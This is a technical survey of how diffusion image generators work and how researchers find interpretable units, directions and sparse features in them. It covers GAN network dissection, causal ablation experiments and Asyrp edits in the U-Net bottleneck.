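# Semantic directions and sparse features inside diffusion image generators

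## How a diffusion image generator works, and two ways to describe a feature in it

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are well-known examples that generate images from a written prompt. Researchers have looked inside such networks for parts that correspond to recognisable things, such as a smile, a tree or a painting style. They have found vectors that put a smile on a face when added to the network's intermediate results, and small changes to the network's weights that adjust an attribute gradually, like a slider. They have also used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find dictionaries of thousands of features, each active on a particular kind of image content. The meaning of a label like "tree feature" depends on how the generator works.

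### From noise to image

Training begins by running the process backwards. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, took real images and mixed Gaussian noise into them over 1,000 steps, until almost nothing but noise remained. A single formula gives the result at any step, so nobody has to add the noise step by step. Write $x_0$ for the clean image and $\epsilon$ for a noise sample of the same size. The noisy image at step $t$ is

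$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. (Ho and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$ for this quantity and use plain $\alpha_t$ for something else.) The training loop picks an image, a step and a noise sample at random, forms $x_t$, and feeds $x_t$ and $t$ to the network. The network outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise, and training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. One network serves all the steps. Ho and colleagues also tried a network that predicts the clean image directly, and early in their experiments it gave worse samples.

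Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again. In each denoising step the network estimates the noise, subtracting the estimate gives a guess at the finished picture, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that guess. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote the step as a sum of three terms. Most people call it the DDIM update, after the paper's title:

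$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t + \sigma_t z_t$$

$$P_t = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

$P_t$ is the predicted clean image. $D_t$ points back towards the noisy image $x_t$ and adds back enough of the estimated noise to match the noise level of step $t-1$. The last term is fresh random noise, which the user can switch off by setting $\sigma_t$ to zero.

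For example, suppose a pixel's clean value is 0.8, the noise sample is −1.0 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.25. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 × 1.0, or −0.466. If the network estimates the noise at −0.9, $P_t$ is about 0.63. With $\alpha_{t-1}$ at 0.36 and no fresh noise, the next value is 0.6 × 0.63 − 0.8 × 0.9, or about −0.34, and the network makes a new estimate from there. The noise estimate enters $P_t$ with a minus sign and $D_t$ with a plus sign, so altering the network's internals during a step changes both terms, and the two changes partly cancel.

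Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero makes the process deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same image. A researcher can therefore generate an image twice from the same noise, change one thing inside the network on the second run, and attribute any difference between the two images to that change. Song and colleagues also found that taking fewer, larger steps from the same starting noise keeps the image's high-level content similar and makes generation 10 to 50 times faster. The original procedure needed about 20 hours to produce 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels on one graphics card. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator that makes each image in a single pass, needed less than a minute.

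### The network that estimates the noise

In most of the models whose internals researchers have studied, the noise estimator is a U-Net. Its down path shrinks the height and width of the image in stages, the bottleneck works at the lowest resolution, and the up path enlarges the result to the original size. Skip connections copy activations from the down path to the matching levels of the up path. Fine detail can bypass the bottleneck this way, so the bottleneck holds only part of what determines the output. Researchers call the bottleneck activations, taken over all the denoising steps, h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses this name and compares editing in h-space to editing with GANs.

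Most current generators run this process on a smaller array that represents the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and an image decoder that turns the latent back into pixels. The diffusion model then learns to denoise latents. Stable Diffusion's encoder turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 array with four channels, which has 48 times fewer numbers. In such a model, $x_0$ is a clean latent, $P_t$ is a predicted clean latent, and the image decoder runs once, at the end.

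The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. At each position in the image array, the U-Net computes a query vector $Q$ from its own activations, and it computes a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each text vector. The layer's output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Each position thus receives a weighted average of the words' values, with the most weight on the words whose keys best match its query. A position where a dog is forming can draw mainly on the word "dog".

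Newer generators have largely dropped the U-Net. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, cut the latent into small patches, turned each patch into a vector, and passed the sequence through a stack of identical transformer blocks. Each of the 28 blocks in their largest model handles the same number of patches, with 1,152 numbers per patch. Because the representation stays the same size throughout, a diffusion transformer has no bottleneck and no h-space. According to *oboro* (2025), U-Nets were mainstream until about 2023, in models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and the transformer models that followed include Stable Diffusion 3 and Sora. In some of these transformers, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), text and image patches have separate weights and meet in a joint attention layer. Methods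 that need only a layer's activations can in principle be applied to diffusion transformers, but those that depend on the U-Net's shape have no direct equivalent.

### Guidance and few-step models

A model that simply follows its training tends to match the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which *Generative Models* (2026) traces through DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network both with and without the conditioning information (class labels in their case, prompts in a text-to-image model) by replacing it at random with an empty token. At generation time the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt $c$ and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

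$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

A higher $w$ gives better individual images and less variety among them. Peebles and Xie write the same rule with a scale $s = 1 + w$, so a scale of 1 means no guidance.

Guidance complicates experiments on the network's internals. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) report in *One-Step is Enough* that adding the same feature in both runs weakens its effect, so they add it in the run with the prompt and subtract it in the run without. Suppose, as a first approximation, that the feature shifts either noise estimate by the same amount $\delta$. By the guidance formula, adding it in both runs shifts the guided estimate by $(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta$, while adding it in the run with the prompt and subtracting it in the other shifts the estimate by $(1+2w)\delta$. A feature's apparent strength therefore depends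 partly on where in this procedure the researcher applies it.

Some models avoid both the double run and the long chain of steps. SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL, uses no guidance and makes an image in one to four steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) describes its training method. A student network starts from the weights of a trained diffusion model and learns to turn a noised image into a clean one in a single pass. Training combines two losses. For the first, a discriminator, as in a GAN, learns to tell the student's images from real ones, and the student learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. For the second, a frozen teacher model denoises a re-noised copy of the student's image, and the student learns to match the result. In a comparison at 512 × 512 pixels, people preferred SDXL Turbo's one-step images to those of every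 rival except SDXL, and its four-step images to SDXL's too.

When SDXL Turbo uses several steps, it produces a full image at each step and adds random noise again before the next. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) notes that this makes the model behave considerably differently from ordinary diffusion, and that add-ons for the original model work less well with it. Adversarial training has since spread widely, and *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists successors that include a one-step video generator. One-step models are convenient for interpretability research because they produce a single set of activations per image, so researchers don't have to work out when a feature acts. An ordinary diffusion model produces a whole trajectory of activations at each layer, and Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) note in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*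 that coarse structure settles early in the trajectory and detail settles late.

### Units, directions and polysemanticity

An activation is a number that a layer computes while the network runs. In the blocks of SDXL Turbo that Surkov and colleagues studied, the activations form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. In a 512 × 512 pixel image, each position corresponds to a square of about 32 × 32 pixels. Each of the 1,280 numbers belongs to a separate channel, or unit, and the obvious way to study the network is to check what each unit is active for, one at a time.

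This often fails because many units are polysemantic, meaning they are active for several unrelated things. The next layer generally takes weighted sums over all the channels, so a concept need not correspond to a single one. Imagine a layer with only two channels, in which a tree adds (1, 1) to the activations and a car adds (1, 0). The first channel rises for both, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them, but the two channels together do. The tree's vector, (1, 1), is a direction that spans both channels, and a researcher can add it to the activations to push the image towards a tree. ("Direction" can also mean a change to the network's weights that alters the image in a consistent way.) A network can hold more directions than it has channels, provided that only a few are in use at any position. Sparse autoencoders rely on this to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few entries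 from a large learned dictionary, in which each entry is a feature.

Even in the two-channel example, the best vector for detecting a tree differs from the best vector for drawing one. The second channel is active only for trees, so it detects them perfectly. But raising that channel alone adds (0, 1), which is a tree's contribution minus a car's. If the picture has no car, the network may never have produced that activation in training, and we can't predict its effect on the image.

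### What a feature is active for and what it draws

Suppose a feature in SDXL Turbo is active at exactly the positions where the finished image shows a tree. The feature may carry information, computed elsewhere in the network, that a tree will be there. It may cause later layers to draw the tree, or it may do both. The label "tree feature" fits all three cases, and the pattern of activity alone does not distinguish them. The phrase "active on trees" is clear for an image classifier, which computes its activations from an existing picture, but ambiguous for a one-step generator, which computes its activations before the picture exists. Researchers encountered a similar problem earlier with units in GANs.

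An activation-based description states what a feature is active for. To write one, a researcher generates many images without altering the model's activations, records the feature's activation at every position, and looks for what the most active images or regions have in common. Once the activations are saved, the method takes little additional compute, and it covers every feature at once. However, the description can be wrong when properties often appear together in images. A feature that is active on trees might be tracking green texture or a vertical shape against sky, and the researcher can only find this out if the images also include those properties without trees, as in lawns and lamp posts.

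An effect-based description states how the image changes when someone adds, strengthens or removes the feature. Each intervention needs a comparison image generated from the same prompt and starting noise. Adding a tree feature where the image would show an empty field tests whether the feature is enough to produce a tree. Setting it to zero where a tree would have stood, called ablation, tests whether the tree depends on it. A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because other features may carry the same information. A very strong addition can push the activations far outside their normal range and damage the image in ways that have little to do with trees. The two descriptions can also disagree, since a feature that is active on whole trees might produce only bark when added elsewhere.

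If adding the feature makes the network draw a tree, this doesn't show whether the feature also records the presence of trees, because it would be active on any tree it had produced. To test that with a tree from another source, a researcher can add noise to a photograph of a tree, feed it to the network, and see whether the feature becomes active. Surkov and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence: examples on which each feature is highly active, and images generated while intervening on features.

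Comparing pairs of images by eye is practical for a few features but not for thousands, so researchers use automatic scores. CLIP similarity measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turns the image and the text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. LPIPS measures how different two images look, as a weighted distance between their activations in an image-recognition network, so a lower value means the images look more alike.

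A raw CLIP score is more useful for comparing two images than for judging one, because the scores fall in a narrow range. *CLIPScore* (2021) found no negative values in four collections of captioned images and multiplied the raw scores by 2.5 to spread them out. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the range too compressed to register partial mismatches with long texts. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, fitted the weights of LPIPS to human judgments of small image patches. Even before fitting, the network distances matched human judgments 67 to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for older measures, while people agreed with one another 74% of the time. Surkov and colleagues plot the LPIPS distance from the unedited image against the CLIP similarity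 to a description of the intended result. An edit that turns a pig into a rabbit and leaves the background alone should have high similarity and low distance. LPIPS alone does not distinguish an edit that ruins the whole picture from a large but successful change, because both move the image far from the original.

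## Units in GANs

Researchers first asked what a generator's "tree unit" does in work on GANs. A GAN generator's single pass starts from a random vector $z$, the latent vector. (The compressed images inside Stable Diffusion share the name "latent" but are a different thing.) In the notation of Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, the generator is a chain of layers

$$y_1 = G_1(z), \qquad y_i = G_i(y_{i-1}), \qquad I = G_L(y_{L-1})$$

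where $I$ is the finished image and each $y_i$ is a stack of feature maps. A feature map holds one unit's activations at all positions. As in a one-step diffusion model, each unit has exactly one feature map per image.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the same labelling method to a GAN generator and an image classifier. The generator was a Progressive GAN, which passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers. Its feature maps grow from 4 × 4 positions to the output size of 256 × 256 pixels. Separate generators were trained on photographs of kitchens and of churches. The photographs had no labels for objects such as ovens or trees, so any unit that matches one of these objects arose from learning to make whole pictures.

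### Network dissection

Network dissection labels each unit with the visual concept whose location best matches where the unit is active. It describes units by their activations, without anyone having to look at the images.

Write $a_u(x,p)$ for the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$. Over a large set of images, find the threshold $t_u$ that this activation exceeds at 1% of all positions. Then enlarge the unit's feature map to the size of the image by interpolation and mark the positions above the threshold. Next, run the image through a segmentation network, a separate model that marks which pixels show which concept. Let $s_c(x,p)$ be 1 where it finds concept $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two marked regions:

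$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[s_c(x,p) \wedge (a_u(x,p) > t_u)\right]}{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[s_c(x,p) \vee (a_u(x,p) > t_u)\right]}$$

The score is the share of positions, over all images, that lie in both regions, divided by the share that lie in at least one. Bau and colleagues scored each unit against 1,825 concepts, labeled it with the best match, and left out matches below 4%.

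The 1% threshold limits how high the IoU can be, so a 4% cut-off is stricter than it sounds. Suppose trees cover 10% of all pixels. The unit's marked region covers only 1%, so even if every marked position falls on a tree, the IoU is only 10%. For a concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels, no unit can reach 4%. A unit that is active only on trees can therefore have a modest score because it marks only a small part of them.

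An earlier version of the method, in *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), avoids this ceiling by choosing a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept. Each threshold maximises the ratio of the mutual information between the two marked regions to their joint entropy. With thresholds chosen this way, one unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes, colours and materials with an IoU of 0.34. Scores from the two papers are not comparable.

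The labels also depend on the segmentation network, which makes many mistakes and lacks labels for some things. *GAN Dissection* compares its labels with human descriptions. Annotators described the image patches that most activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator. At least half of the descriptions agreed on one word for 201 of the units, and dissection gave a confident label to 154 of those. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. In the five failures, people had looked at only the 20 most active images, while the program had analyzed over 1,000. People called one such unit "sofa" and dissection called it "ceiling", because sofas dominated the top 20 and ceilings dominated the larger sample. Dissection had no label for another unit, which was active on the white bars of letterboxed pictures.

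### The same test on a classifier and a generator

The classifier in the 2020 comparison was VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer match 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although its training labels named only scenes. Unit 150 matches aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues applied a threshold to its peak activation on a separate collection of photographs and picked out the aeroplanes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The unit can reasonably be called a detector because its activation depends on a picture that already exists.

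Bau and colleagues tested whether the classifier uses such units by setting them to zero one at a time and measuring how much accuracy fell for each scene class. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut the accuracy of telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, ski-resort accuracy was still 77.7%.

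In this experiment, the researchers chose units by their effect and then found that the units' labels made sense. But a classifier outputs only class scores. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, calls such evidence circumstantial because the scores don't show what the classifier perceives once a unit is removed. A generator outputs a picture, so anyone can see whether the trees are missing.

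Object matches are most common in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, but in the kitchen generator, a Progressive GAN, they peak in the middle, at layer5, which has a grid of 16 × 16 positions. In that layer, 19 units match whole objects, 41 match object parts, six match colours and one matches a material. This order makes sense because a classifier takes pixels as input and a generator outputs them. In a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no object matches in the first layer, many in layers 4 to 7, and mostly materials, edges and colours from layer 10 onwards.

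The two networks also differ in what an activation can mean. Unit 381 of the kitchen generator is active where lampshades appear. Bau and colleagues argue that the unit belongs to the computation that renders lampshades and does not detect them, because it activates before the image exists. They are right that the unit cannot respond to a finished picture. But belonging to that computation does not show that the unit contributes much to the lampshades, because every unit in the layer belongs to it, including any whose information later layers hardly use. Bau and colleagues themselves say that a match between a unit and an object does not prove that the unit causes the object, and they treat a match as a reason to intervene on the unit.

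Unit 314 of the same generator matches parts of windows, so "window unit" fairly describes what it is active for, but the generator can draw windows without it. Bau and colleagues took 800 generated images in which windows fill more than 5% of the picture and 800 in which they don't. Using a single threshold on the unit's peak activation, they classified 78.2% of the images correctly. But the generator often produces large windows while unit 314 is inactive, which suggests that other units can draw windows too.

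Other units don't fit a single label. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) collected the 20 images with the highest activation for each unit in a layer of a church generator. The images for some units had obvious content in common, but those for others were mixed, which suggests that the latter units are polysemantic.

A unit is just one direction among infinitely many in a layer's activations, but units match concepts better than random directions do, at least in AlexNet, an older classifier. Bau found that individual units in one layer matched 72 concepts. After a random rotation of the same activations, which loses no information, the new axes matched only 18. The test did not cover directions found by a deliberate search, such as training a sparse autoencoder, and these might match concepts better still.

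### Measuring a causal effect

Bau and colleagues define an effect-based score for a set of units in *GAN Dissection*. Take a set $U$ of units in one layer and a region $P$ of the image. Generate the image once with those units set to zero in that region, giving $x_a$ (ablation), and once with them set to a high constant, giving $x_i$ (insertion). The constant is the units' average activation at places where the generator draws the concept. The segmentation network then measures how much of the concept each image contains, and the average causal effect (ACE) is the difference:

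$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_i)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\left[s_c(x_a)\right]$$

Dividing the effect by the concept's usual frequency makes rare things, such as doors, comparable with common ones. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the picture, 25% with the units forced on and 4% with them forced off. The raw effect is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, and dividing by 0.10 gives a normalised effect of 2.1.

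The score adds the effect of inserting a set of units to the effect of ablating it, but an effect-based description should keep the two separate. A set that creates many trees when inserted but removes none when ablated can score as well as a set that does a little of both. Bau and colleagues' separate results for ablation and insertion are therefore more informative than the combined score.

Objects tend to depend on several units at once, so the next problem is to find a good set. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a number $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to intervene on it. At 1 the unit goes fully to zero in the ablated image and fully to the constant in the inserted one, and at 0 it keeps its own value. They then adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent to solve

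$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha\left(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\,\|\alpha\|_2\right)$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises intervening on many units, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Most locations in an image are uninformative about a rare object, so half of the training examples come from locations where the object is present and half from locations where it would appear if every unit in the layer were set to its constant. The search starts from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit begins at 1, and ends by keeping the 20 units with the largest values. The set chosen by causal effect therefore refines the activation-based ranking and is not independent of it.

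### Removing trees

*GAN Dissection* tests whether units whose activations closely match trees also have a large effect on the trees in generated church scenes. Bau and colleagues set growing numbers of tree units to zero, choosing them either by IoU, which measures that match, or by optimised causal effect. As they zeroed more units, the trees dwindled and the buildings stayed. Choosing units by causal effect removed trees more strongly, but this method has a built-in advantage because the optimisation maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

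In 2020 Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in layer4 of the church generator only by their IoU with trees, then removed the top 20. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Those 20 units are about 4% of the layer, so the loss would have been about 4% if every unit contributed equally to trees. IoU clearly predicts the effect of removing the group, but it may not predict the effect of each unit, since the total could be the same even if a few of the 20 did nothing.

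A separate experiment in *GAN Dissection* suggests that removing just any 20 units would not damage the picture this much. Bau and colleagues set to zero 20 units that were active on visible flaws in the images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Setting 20 random units to zero left it at 43.17. Removing larger sets does cause general damage. When Tousi and colleagues removed more and more units to get rid of a stain in the corner of a church picture, the stain shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated.

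Almost half of the tree pixels remained after the 20 units were removed, and some objects are even harder to remove. In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues could erase most people, curtains and windows by removing 20 units for each type of object, but tables and chairs only became smaller. Windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that an object is hard to remove when nearly all the training photographs of that kind of room contain it, as with chairs in conference rooms and windows in bedrooms.

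Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, offer a more mechanical explanation. After each convolution, the Progressive GAN rescales the activations at every position by their root mean square over the $M$ channels:

$$b^j = \frac{a^j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}(a^k)^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Suppose the activations at one position are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the first belongs to a painting unit. Rescaling changes them to about 1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58. If the painting unit is set to zero before rescaling, the other three become about 1.15 each, twice as large as with the painting unit active. Removing one object's units therefore strengthens whatever else was weakly present at the same position.

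To isolate this process, Liu and colleagues ran a conference-room generator with its units either intact or ablated, each time using the rescaling factors from either the intact run or the ablated run. Comparing the four results showed that the rescaling fills in the area of the removed object. Many units contribute to chairs, so after the top 20 are ablated, the rescaling restores the chairs from the remaining units. Only a few units contribute strongly to paintings, so the paintings disappear, but doors and windows sometimes appear in their place. Ceiling lights disappear cleanly.

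When Bau and colleagues set the tree units to zero in church scenes, walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood. They conclude that the generator computes parts of the building that the final picture hides. That may be right, but strengthened building activations could also produce a plausible wall, and the published comparison does not distinguish between these explanations. Liu and colleagues studied only conference rooms, so their work does not test this in church scenes. In either case, the picture after an ablation reflects both the missing units and whatever takes their place.

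### Adding doors

In their 2020 insertion test, Bau and colleagues took the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors in layer4 of the church generator and raised each one to its threshold $t_u$ at a single position. That layer's grid is 8 × 8, so one position corresponds to a patch of about 32 × 32 pixels. They tried every position in 10,000 images and counted the new door pixels.

Whether a door appeared depended heavily on the location. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or the sky. The intervention was the same each time, but the new doors varied in size and style to suit the building. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues saw the same pattern with 20 door units chosen by the causal ranking. They also found that an insertion sometimes just enlarged an existing door.

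The door units supply a signal that later layers either turn into a particular door or suppress. Bau and colleagues traced this signal by measuring how much the activations in each later layer changed relative to their usual size. A small change at layer4 grew until it peaked at layer12, and its effect on the last layers was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The researchers describe this as the generator enforcing a relationship between objects, but do not explain how the later layers suppress the door.

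Later layers may draw a door only when they receive a door signal and a wall signal together, and a patch of sky has no wall signal. This would explain the suppression without a rule against doors in the sky. Door units would rarely, if ever, have been active in the sky during training, so the later layers would not have been trained to respond to them there. Under either explanation, a description of these units has to include the setting. The images that activate them most would show doors on buildings, but not that the same activation does nothing elsewhere. A description based on a single test of the units' effect would be no better, because a researcher who tried a treetop would conclude that they have none.

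### Directions in the latent space

Methods that look for directions carried over most directly from GANs to diffusion models, starting with h-space. Network dissection took longer, and *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) still listed its use on diffusion models as unexplored. InterFaceGAN, the method of *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces that have an attribute from faces that lack it. Moving the latent vector across the boundary changes the attribute. GANSpace needs no labels. Härkönen and colleagues sample many latent vectors and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the network's internal representation of them varies most. They then move along each direction and name it after its effect. The edits often have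 side effects. For example, making a car sportier can also put an open road behind it. The edits also depend on context, so the "wrinkles" direction ages adults but hardly alters a child. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, got cleaner edits by replacing principal components with independent components.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) returned to studying single channels, here the numbers that control the strength of each feature map in StyleGAN2, a later GAN. They kept the overlap test from network dissection but replaced the activation map with a gradient map, which marks where the image would change if the channel's value changed slightly. In a face generator, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels that act on feature maps had a consistent local effect, mostly on clothes or hair. Separate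 channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

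## Directions in the U-Net bottleneck

A GAN makes its picture from one latent vector, so researchers had an obvious place to look for directions. The nearest equivalent in a diffusion model is the starting noise $x_T$, which determines the picture when sampling is deterministic. But $x_T$ has as many numbers as the picture, and moving it along a direction tends to distort the result. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked in the U-Net's bottleneck instead. They found that adding a suitable vector to the activations there makes different faces smile, without changing the model's weights. They called the space of these activations h-space and their editing procedure the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

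### How Asyrp edits a picture

Asyrp first runs deterministic DDIM sampling backwards on a real photograph, so that each step adds the noise the network estimates. This inversion gives a starting noise $x_T$ from which ordinary sampling reproduces the photograph almost exactly.

Sampling then runs forwards again from $x_T$, with two runs of the U-Net per step. The first run is normal. The second adds a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activations and produces a shifted noise estimate, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\Delta h_t)$. Asyrp uses the shifted estimate only in the predicted clean image $P_t$ and keeps the normal estimate in $D_t$, the term that points back towards the noisy image:

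$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Kwon and colleagues apply the shift only during an editing interval, which they end when the LPIPS distance between the photograph and $P_t$ falls to 0.33, because by then $P_t$ shows nearly everything the finished picture will. For a smile this happens at step 513 of 1,000, counting down, so the edit covers roughly the first half of the process. Bigger changes need a longer interval, which lasts until step 446 for turning a face into a Pixar character and until step 321 for a Frida Kahlo self-portrait. Ordinary denoising follows, and on faces the last 167 steps add fresh random noise, which sharpens the image.

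The shift itself comes from a small network with two convolutional layers, which takes the bottleneck activations and the step number as input. Kwon and colleagues train one such network per attribute, using CLIP and a pair of texts such as "face" and "smiling face". Let $\Delta T$ be the difference between CLIP's vectors for the two texts and $\Delta I$ the difference between its vectors for the edited and unedited $P_t$. The training loss is

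$$\lambda_1\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}\right) + \lambda_2\,\big|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\big|$$

The first term rewards a change in the image that matches the change in the text, and the second penalises changing more than necessary. Training uses 1,000 images and takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

An Asyrp direction is therefore effect-based. Training selects it for its effect on the image, and the loss does not depend on whether the bottleneck of an unedited smiling face contains the same vector. For some attributes, an activation-based description is hardly possible. The face model, for example, was trained on celebrity photographs that included no Pixar characters, but a shift in its bottleneck produces one. A church model likewise produced factories and department stores.

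To test the choice of layer, Kwon and colleagues trained the same kind of shift at other points of the U-Net. Shifts in the first six layers hardly changed the picture. The layers on either side of the bottleneck worked but were hard to tune, and most later layers produced severe artefacts. They also compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Eighty participants preferred Asyrp's results 95% of the time for familiar facial attributes and 77% of the time for churches.

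### Whether the edit needs the asymmetry

Kwon and colleagues justify the second run of the U-Net with a theorem. Suppose the noise estimate shifts by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both $P_t$ and $D_t$. The next noisy image then changes by $c_t\,\Delta\epsilon$, where

$$c_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The first part of $c_t$ comes from $D_t$ and the second from $P_t$. When the steps are small, $\alpha_{t-1}$ is close to $\alpha_t$ and the two parts nearly cancel. If $\alpha$ rises from 0.500 to 0.505 in one step, $c_t$ is 0.704 − 0.711, or about −0.007. Shifting $P_t$ alone gives −0.711, which is about 100 times as large. Kwon and colleagues conclude that shifting both terms leaves the final image unchanged. To show this, they added random noise to the noise estimate in both terms and got an almost identical image.

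The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Collecting the terms of the deterministic DDIM update gives

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}}\;x_t + c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

so the network's entire noise estimate enters with the same small coefficient. If a contribution of that size were negligible over the whole process, the network's own output would be negligible too, and sampling would never turn noise into a picture. Small contributions that point the same way for hundreds of steps add up. The demonstration with random noise doesn't settle the matter either, because it shifts the noise estimate at random and not along a meaningful bottleneck direction.

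Experiments on faces support this reading. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues add the shift to both terms, which needs only one run of the U-Net per step. Edits with and without the asymmetry looked very similar once they adjusted the strength of the direction. They conclude that Asyrp amplifies an edit but is not necessary for one. They compared only a handful of faces by eye, but a few clear edits are enough to refute the claim that symmetric shifts must cancel.

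The amplification depends on step size. For a large step from $\alpha_t = 0.25$ to $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.36$, $c_t$ is −0.24, compared with −1.04 when only $P_t$ is shifted, so the asymmetry strengthens the edit only about fourfold. A direction that seems to have no effect in one sampler may therefore just need a larger multiplier.

### Linearity, transfer and consistency

Adding a vector is only a useful way to edit if the same vector works on many images. The small network in Asyrp takes the bottleneck activations as input, so it could produce a different shift for every face. To test whether one shift works across images, Kwon and colleagues optimised a smile shift directly on one image and added it to other images, where the faces also smiled. A shift in the noise estimate, optimised in the same way, distorted the other images. The average of the shifts for 20 random images also gave almost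 the same edits as the individual shifts.

Doubling or halving a shift smoothly strengthens or weakens the attribute, which is evidence of linearity. Reversing the smile shift moves a face away from smiling, although training never used negative strengths. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produces a face with all three attributes. A reproduction, *asyrp extension*, confirmed the smooth behaviour for smiles at strengths from −1 to 1 but did not match the original CLIP scores, reporting 0.91 and 0.95 for "Neanderthal" where Kwon and colleagues had 0.805. The evidence is mostly example pictures, so it supports only approximate linearity over a modest range.

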